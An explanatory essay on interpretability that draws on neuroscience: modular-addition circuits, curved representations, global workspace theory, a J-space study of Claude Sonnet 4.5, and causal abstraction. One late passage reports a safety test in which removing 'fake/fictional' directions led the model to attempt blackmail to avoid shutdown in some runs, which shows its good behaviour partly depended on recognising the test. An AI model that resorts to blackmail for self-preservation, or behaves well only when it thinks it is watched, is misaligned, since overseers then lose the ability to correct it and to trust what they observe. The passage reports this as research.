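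The account also helped to explain grokking, in which networks like this one memorise the training sums early, fail on other sums for a long time, and then suddenly get nearly all of them right. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do using only its five rings, and found that the rings had been forming gradually long before accuracy on the other sums jumped. The jump came as weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, removed the memorised answers.

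Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same*, compared networks saved at different stages of training, using a measure that ignores which units carry a mechanism. In their network, the rings kept reorganising even after the jump in accuracy. The measure works only for networks that use multiplication in place of the usual nonlinear functions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar solution in a quite different design, an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures using periodic features and the same trigonometric identities.

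### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention so that it always mixed the two numbers equally. These networks also placed numbers on circles but seemed to add them differently. Zhong and colleagues called the original method the Clock, and they called the new one the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle.

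The Pizza algorithm starts by finding the midpoint of two points on the circle. All four sums in the table equal 2 on a 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Angles | Angles added (Clock) | Direction of midpoint (Pizza) | Distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 12 + 2 | 0°, 60° | 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 270°, 150° | 420° = 60° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | 420° = 60° | none | 0 |

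For an answer of 60°, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, which points to 30° in one direction and 210° in the other. Each answer has its own line. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since twice 30° is 60° and twice 210° is 420°, which is the same angle as 60°. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU units are enough to produce an absolute value. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which ordinary attention can do.

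The last row shows the Pizza's weakness. Because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, although 10 + 4 is 2 and 11 + 5 is 4. A Pizza network should therefore make more mistakes when its two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting a fixed-attention network down to one circle. It got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

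Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular representations, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some networks placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are really the same algorithm. They sorted the units by ring and studied each group as a single object, looking at what the units receive before the ReLU. For most units this input is close to a sum of two waves, which another identity turns into a product:

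$$\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi) = 2\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a shift that differs from unit to unit. The right-hand side contains half the sum, as the Pizza's midpoints do, and it shrinks when the two numbers are nearly opposite. A true Clock would already have the full sum at this stage, and its points would lie on the circle. But when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks, they found that its points filled a disc, like those of a Pizza network, and that two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in both networks. They found the same similarity in statistics from hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

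This seems persuasive about the first stage of the calculation. It does little to weaken Nanda and colleagues' main result, because their strongest tests concern how the network represents the numbers at the start and the sum at the end, which are much the same for both methods. But the two kinds of network still differ on Zhong and colleagues' own measures. One measure runs from 0, when the score for the right answer depends entirely on the difference between the inputs, to 1, when the score doesn't depend on that difference at all. Its value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The dispute is therefore partly about how much two networks must differ to count as using separate algorithms.

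McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4, and 2 is the only hour that leaves both remainders. Each ring in a network similarly narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the sets for several rings overlap only around the right answer. Although this description is abstract, it can be tested, because it predicts that the number of rings should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this across a wide range of moduli.

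### Curves in language models

Larger models also contain rings and curves. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists examples from the past few years, including loops for days of the week and months, and smooth curves for years in history. Another example is the curve for the number of characters in a line of text that Gurnee and colleagues described in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model has to track how full a line is to break it in the right place.

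In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, which Goodfire cites, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models, including a Llama-3.1 model, represent numbers on a helix. The helix combines several circles with a straight line for overall size. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using a version of the Clock. If they are right, it's less surprising that researchers had so much trouble finding a carried 1 in Llama, since adding angles doesn't require one.

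Curvature also matters when researchers edit a model's activations. Suppose the months lie on a circle and we want to move an activation from January to July. A straight path passes through the centre, which doesn't represent any month. Goodfire demonstrated this problem in a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The model represented the car's position along a curve in its activations. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car travelled smoothly over the hill, but moving it in a straight line garbled the images and sometimes made the car jump to a different place.

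Sparse autoencoders describe activations with straight directions, so they tend to break a curve into pieces. Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder needed 23 dictionary entries to reconstruct it. Their labels included words beginning with "Hor" and terms about statistical correlation, but none mentioned rhyme. Goodfire chose this example and is developing an alternative method, but the example shows how accurate labels for the pieces can leave out what the pieces have in common.

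### Two views of explanation

In *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer describe two ways neuroscientists explain cognition. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains it by specific neurons, their connections and what each neuron does to the signals it receives. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by spaces of population activity and movements within or between them, and treats the identity of the cells and their wiring as secondary. Barack and Krakauer think only the Hopfieldian view has the resources to explain cognition.

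Their case is strongest where many different circuits do the same thing. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a small circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs, in which three types of neuron fire repeatedly in a fixed order. They tested more than 20 million combinations of different versions of each neuron and different strengths for each synapse. About 2% of these, or over 400,000 circuits, produced a rhythm that met all their criteria for a realistic one. Some circuits with almost indistinguishable rhythms had very different neurons and synapses. A description of the rhythm therefore fits all of these circuits, which a list of one circuit's synapse strengths would not do.

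The details still matter when conditions change. Later work from Marder's laboratory found that circuits with similar rhythms at normal temperatures can break down in different ways when they get too hot. Similarly, the two kinds of adding network give the same answers until an experimenter cuts them down to a single circle.

The fly's compass also suggests that Barack and Krakauer go too far in ranking the two views. A bump moving round a ring correctly describes what the population does, but explaining why the bump moves when the fly turns requires the two mirror-image sets of neurons and their connections. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers who find a selective unit check whether the population can do without it, and that those who find a population structure check whether a few units would be enough.

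If different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, researchers need a way to tell when two networks share an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. It rests on causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple description fits a detailed system. They make variants of each network by altering only parts outside its circuit. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network's activations should be no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. On the Mary-and-John task, agreement averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language model but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier studies that found a different circuit in each family.

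### Artefacts and simplified models

A smooth curve can also come from the method of analysis. If a point moves at random through a space with very many dimensions, the first principal component of its path captures about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, and plotting one against the other gives an arch. The walk has no hidden variable, and its only structure is that each position is close to the one before. A recording that drifts slowly has the same structure, so an arch in a plot of neural activity is weak evidence of anything more than slow drift.

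The mouse's ring is a much safer inference, because it was a closed loop, it matched the mouse's heading, which the analysis had not used, and it persisted in sleep. If heading is the only thing that varies in an experiment, and cells respond to it smoothly, their joint activity has to trace a loop, whatever the circuit does with heading. The sleep recordings help with this problem too, because the mouse's head isn't turning while it sleeps.

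The loop of months in language models has the same problem. Goodfire attributes it to the training text, in which neighbouring months appear in similar contexts. The loop might reflect the text as edge filters reflect photographs, and finding it doesn't show that the model computes with it. Moving activations along a curve, as Goodfire did with the car, is a better test of whether it does.

Even a summary that passes such tests may hold only for familiar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models, for example by keeping only the main dimensions of the activations. The simplified models imitated the originals well on inputs like those in training, but less well on new kinds, such as more deeply nested brackets. Sometimes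 only the original handled the new inputs correctly, so a researcher who studied only the simplified model would have missed whatever made the original succeed on them.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the adding network, because it has only 12,769 possible inputs and a researcher can test a simplified version of the network on all of them. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so researchers need to test a curve found with one kind of text on other kinds, especially those on which the model still performs well.

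## Describing a function without locating it: the global workspace

Global workspace theory began with a claim about what some part of the brain must do and no settled view of which part does it, whereas the researchers who found the mouse's ring knew which cells to record before they began. The American psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). He proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, speech and movement, which work in parallel and mostly can't use each other's results. In his theory, a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when the brain selects it and makes it available to all the processors at once.

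For example, someone who notices a smell of gas can mention it, open a window, work out which tap is on and remember it a week later. Their brain also uses signals from the inner ear to keep them upright, but they can't report those signals or use them for much else. In Baars's terms, the smell has entered the workspace but the balance signals haven't. Philosophers call this kind of availability "access consciousness". They disagree about whether subjective experience is anything more, and experiments on the workspace mostly don't test this.

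Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise a later version of the theory that they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, which does identify some of the neurons involved. In this version, cells with long axons amplify the selected information, sustain it and share it across the cortex. These cells occur throughout the brain but are densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal areas. This version predicts that about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, activity either dies away or flares up ("ignition") into a sustained, widespread state, with little in between. It also predicts a narrow capacity, so that one item in the workspace keeps others out.

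### A test of where and when

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the neuronal version of workspace theory against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness mainly to the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories helped set the predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or implanted electrodes.

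If the prefrontal cortex is central to the workspace, it should carry information about what people see. It should also ignite when a picture appears and again when it vanishes, because both events change what the person is aware of. The researchers could decode a picture's category from frontal areas but found little sign there of other things people could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned. They generally found no ignition when pictures vanished. The lasting synchrony that the rival theory predicted at the back of the cortex didn't appear either.

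These results are evidence against particular claims about where the workspace is and when it changes. They are much weaker evidence against Baars's original claim, because some other set of areas might do the sharing. However, if any set of areas could do it, no recording from one area can refute the claim. A direct test would replace one conscious content with another and check whether speech, reasoning and planning all change to match, but nobody can do that to a person.

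### Finding the J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They started from the sign of consciousness that neuroscientists rely on most, a person's ability to report what they are conscious of, and looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

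Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses calculus to measure how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts. Combining this with the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

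Averaging across texts affects which directions the lens picks out. If a push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in a text about webs and lowers it by 2 in a text about cars, and a push in another raises it by 1 in both, the averages are 0 and 1. The lens therefore ignores the first direction and picks out the second, which reflects a general readiness to output "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues call the sums of a few such directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer's activations. Its directions run across the same units that carry everything else, so it has no units of its own. The lens starts to show sensible words about a third of the way through the model, and shortly before the end it shows the next word of the output instead. In one test, the researchers told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying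 a sentence about a painting. Midway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the text.

### Swapping the contents

A readout like this is only decoding, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping an activation's coordinates along them. If an activation has a "spider" coordinate of 3 and an "ant" coordinate of 0.5, the swap changes them to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything at right angles to the two directions unchanged. The researchers tested five properties that psychologists associate with conscious access.

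| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | ask the model to think of a sport, swap "soccer" for "rugby", then ask for the name | the model names rugby; across categories, the new word reaches the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Deliberate control | tell the model to think about something while it copies a text | the concept often appears in the J-space, and almost never does without the instruction |
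| Silent reasoning | swap the unspoken middle step of a two-step question | the top answer changes to match in 70% of trials |
| Many uses | make the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | the top answer changes to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Selectivity | swap the language of a Spanish passage for French | the model says the passage is in French but continues it in Spanish |

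The first result is the least surprising, since the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so silent reasoning is a better test. When Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the top answer from 8 to 6. The model apparently used the animal to work out the number, because swaps of the middle step (here, the animal) took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contained some of "8" and the swap altered the answer directly.

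The researchers also built a representation of each middle step without the J-lens, by averaging activations over several prompts that imply it. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which explained about 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in only 6% of trials. A decoder would therefore find most of its information about the spider in the remainder, which the model mostly doesn't use to produce the answer.

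Selectivity best distinguishes a workspace from a set of directions that is merely important. Gurnee and colleagues tested it again with the count of characters in a line, which earlier work had found to be represented along a curve in another Claude model. While Sonnet continued a text, breaking its lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model represents the count in both cases, but the count enters the J-space only when the model has to report it or reason with it.

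They then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When the band was wide, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements hardly fell. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held the intermediate results.

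The contrast between flexible and automatic tasks is easy to overinterpret. Gurnee and colleagues had a clear prediction for the Spanish passage and the line lengths, but they admit that they can't tell in advance whether an arbitrary task will be flexible or automatic. They suggest defining "automatic" in a language model as independent of the J-space. If researchers adopt that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space will be true by definition rather than an empirical finding.

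### How far the likeness goes

Dehaene and Naccache commented on drafts of the study and asked for evidence of ignition. Gurnee and colleagues responded by feeding the model blends of two country names, such as 60% one and 40% the other. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space becomes meaningful, the activation was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

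Capacity is harder to state, because about 25 J-lens directions are active at once but many of them are aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, almost the whole category appeared after a few words, including animals that hadn't come up yet. The category disappeared within a few words when the list changed to colours.

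At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, the researchers also adapted a test in which people have to avoid an obvious response. They gave the model a passage that implied France without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the J-space barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when asked for a different country. General damage to the model would probably have affected both tasks.

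Some parts of the theory have no known counterpart in the model. The brain's workspace relies on loops that keep activity going, and a transformer has none within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues found no separate modules for a workspace to connect, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so it probably gives a distorted picture of whatever workspace the model has.

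Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules, as Baars's theory requires. They find the evidence for the first claim strong and the evidence for the second suggestive, partly because the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later layers, which makes the unusually wide effects of those directions less surprising.

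Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the study a landmark, though they have an obvious interest in a theory they helped build. In the same set of commentaries, Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model.

### Explaining a capacity without finding its parts

The neuronal theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space has no dedicated units. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as an implementation detail that matters to neuroscience but has little bearing on whether a machine can have a workspace. A long line of argument in philosophy and cognitive science supports this view.

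David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of explanation, using a shop till as one example. The first level is what the till does and why. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which goods reach the counter. The second is the method, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The third is the machinery, which could be cogs or transistors. Someone can establish that a till adds, and why it should, without opening it.

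In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins argued that a scientist can explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities that together amount to it. A cook's ability to bake a cake, for example, breaks down into measuring, mixing and timing. The whole cook does each of these, so the explanation doesn't require a separate part of the cook that does the mixing. Baars's theory breaks down conscious access in the same way, into selecting a piece of information, holding it, and making it available to other processes.

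Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that very different physical systems can have the same psychological state, an idea philosophers call multiple realisability. If both a person and an octopus can be in pain, pain can't be identical to one kind of state in a human brain. The crab and lobster circuits that produce the same rhythm with different synapses are a modest biological example.

A functional description is true of a system if the system's states affect one another in the way the description specifies. Many arrangements of parts can produce those effects, including ones in which every step involves thousands of parts that also do other things. So the description can be true even if no single part carries out the function, and failing to find such a part is no evidence against it. For example, Lashley could not find where in the brain his rats stored the maze habit, but this was no evidence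 that they had forgotten the maze.

### The mechanists' reply

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver accept that such descriptions can be useful but deny that they are complete. In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), they argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out. Once scientists fill in that structure, they have a full mechanistic explanation. Until then, the analysis may describe only one way a system could produce the behaviour.

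Claude's arithmetic shows why this objection is serious. The schoolbook account of addition, in which you carry the 1, is a good functional analysis and predicts the right answers. But the attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed Claude 3.5 Haiku adding in a different way, which nobody could have discovered from the answers alone.

Daniel Weiskopf defends a more independent role for psychological models in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011). He argues that the elements of a good model may not match the parts of the system one to one. An element may correspond to activity shared by several parts, and a part may contribute to several elements. Such a model can still meet the usual standards for an explanation, for example by correctly predicting the effects of a change to the system. On this view, the model isn't an incomplete sketch of the system's parts, because adding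 detail would not make its elements match them.

Both sides would reject the schoolbook account of Haiku's addition, because both require the steps in an explanation to be real steps. They disagree about whether each step needs its own part. The spider experiment supports Weiskopf on this, at least if the parts are units. "Spider" is a real step, since swapping it changes the answer in the right way, but it has no unit of its own. A mechanist could reasonably reply that the directions are the parts, but then finding the parts no longer means finding a place in the network.

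Piccinini and Craver have the stronger argument about how concepts enter the J-space. Baars's theory includes competition for entry, so an account that omits the entry mechanism is incomplete as a description of function as well as of wiring. This gap is also why Butlin and colleagues do not accept that the J-space is a unified stream.

### Levels, and where to begin

Some researchers want to study functions and parts together. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics of interpretability research raise many of the objections that cognitive neuroscientists have faced for decades. It recommends explaining a network at several levels and using what is known at each level to constrain the others. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues,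 2024) makes a similar case and sorts the tools of both fields by Marr's levels. Both papers are proposals, and neither shows that its approach leads to better explanations.

The J-space study illustrates how levels can constrain each other. The functional claim led the researchers to look for contents that a model can report, and the swaps tested how the model uses them. The researchers then examined the weights and found that feed-forward layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. This would be expected if many parts of the model use those directions, and a different finding would have counted against the functional claim.

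Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of work on units and circuits have produced little of practical use, and that a system as complex as a large language model may be impossible for people to understand in terms of its smallest parts. Meteorologists don't predict storms by tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly recommend working from the top down, starting with a property of the whole model, such as honesty, and looking for the activation pattern that goes with it.

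Representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop, works this way and doesn't require researchers to work out what any unit does. A researcher records activations while the model follows instructions to be honest and instructions to lie, and finds the direction that best separates the two sets. Adding that direction to the activations can make the model more honest.

The J-lens is also a top-down method, and it has produced at least one result useful for safety research. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a test in which an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space early on. After the researchers removed the directions for these words and related ones, the model remarked that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. So part of the model's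 good behaviour depended on recognising the test, though in most runs it still did not attempt blackmail.

But top-down methods find what researchers think to look for, or in this case what has a one-word name. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might become automatic and bypass the J-space. Researchers would then need some knowledge of the rest of the network to find it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that work on units has little to show also looks weaker since Goodfire's results of November 2026.

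### Causal abstraction

Whichever end researchers start from, they need a way to tell whether a high-level description is true of a network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues proposed one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The description takes the form of an algorithm $A$ with named variables. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network $N$ into values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every allowed intervention $i$,

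$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

If the description is correct, changing the network and then translating the result (the left side) gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm (the right side).

Suppose the algorithm for adding three numbers is $(a + b) + c$. It first computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. Now take a network with a layer of two units:

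$$p = 2S - c, \qquad q = 2c - S, \qquad \text{output} = p + q$$

The output is right because $p + q = S + c$, but neither unit holds $a + b$ alone, since both mix it with $c$. The combination $(2p + q)/3$ equals $S$, and $(p + 2q)/3$ equals $c$.

We can test the description by first running the network on 2, 3 and 4, which gives $p = 6$, $q = 3$ and an output of 9. We then take the value of $a + b$, which is 8, from a run on 1, 7 and 6, where $p = 10$ and $q = 4$. According to the algorithm, replacing the first run's $a + b = 5$ with this 8 and keeping $c = 4$ will give 12.

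| What the experimenter replaces | $p$ | $q$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| $p$ only | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| $q$ only | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| both units | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| the combination that equals $a + b$, with $c$ held fixed | 12 | 0 | 12 |

An experimenter who tested the units one at a time, or both together, would wrongly conclude that the network never computes $a + b$, because the network represents the sum in a combination of the two units. The search for a carried 1 in Llama used replacements of this kind. The spider swap follows the same logic, with the animal as the intermediate variable.

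### When every algorithm fits

The definition places no limit on $\tau$, which is a serious weakness. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with unrestricted maps and fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network. They also trained very flexible maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the Mary-and-John task. The maps still reached 100% accuracy on replacements that supposedly showed the models using a specific algorithm for it.

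One of their assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations in each layer. A flexible map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the input from its activation and returns the value of $a + b$. When the experimenter sets $a + b$ to 8, the map substitutes an activation that makes the network output 12. Every replacement succeeds, but the map has done all the addition. Researchers therefore can't learn anything about the network from an excellent score unless they also specify what the map was allowed to compute.

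Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, as alignment search does. This makes the test harder to pass, but perhaps too strict. If a network represents months on a circle or numbers on a helix, a test limited to one straight direction may miss a variable the network uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, so the gains from nonlinear maps on the 2025 benchmark are hard to interpret.

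### Several descriptions of one network

Even with a simple map, more than one description can fit the same network. Suppose another adding network has three units that hold $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an output that adds them up. With the same two runs as before, setting $a + b$ to 8 gives 12, as $(a + b) + c$ predicts. But setting $b + c$ to 13 gives 15, as $a + (b + c)$ predicts. Both descriptions pass every test of this kind, and arguably neither is right, because the network adds all three numbers in one step.

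The network with units $p$ and $q$ doesn't have this problem. The inputs 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4 produce identical activations in its layer, but $b + c$ is 7 for the first and 6 for the second, so no map can recover $b + c$ from the layer. This means the algorithm $a + (b + c)$ doesn't fit the network there. Information missing from a layer can therefore be better evidence for an algorithm than information that is still present.

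Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguity systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of two inputs is on", and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They tested two approaches that researchers use. When they first found a circuit and then worked out what it did, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

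They leave open whether this matters. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a model may be happy with any description that works. But two descriptions that agree on every test so far can give different predictions for a new kind of input, and safety researchers usually care about inputs nobody has tried. Large networks might be less ambiguous than tiny ones, because a description has to match more intermediate steps, or more ambiguous, because there are more places to find a description that fits. Checking every candidate isn't possible at that size.

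### Restrictions that give the claim content

Researchers can make a functional claim easier to refute by limiting what they may adjust after seeing the results. The simplest way is to fix the kind of map in advance, run the same procedure on a network with random weights, and count only the difference between the trained and random networks' scores as evidence about training. A stricter way is to build the map without using the task. Researchers can also require one map to work for several uses of a variable, and state beforehand which behaviours the intervention should not change.

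The J-space swaps do fairly well by these standards. The directions come from 1,000 unrelated texts, so nobody trained the one for "spider" to produce answers about spiders. The same France–China swap had to work for capitals, languages and continents, and the Spanish passage had to continue in Spanish. The swaps failed in 116 of the 192 trials at normal strength, which is a weakness in the account but also shows that the map can't fit every possible result.

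None of this separates the three claims that Butlin and his co-authors distinguish, because a set of independent representations could pass most of the same tests as a unified stream. The best evidence for shared machinery concerns a small group of attention heads that copy J-space contents from one position to another. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the top 1% of heads by this measure, the model's rate of reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%, while deleting random heads did not lower it. But those heads may serve only part of the J-space, since the researchers chose them by average scores. A more decisive experiment would find and disable the mechanism that lets concepts into the J-space. If there is one stream, animals, countries and line lengths should all stop entering together, and any that still enter normally must have a separate route.
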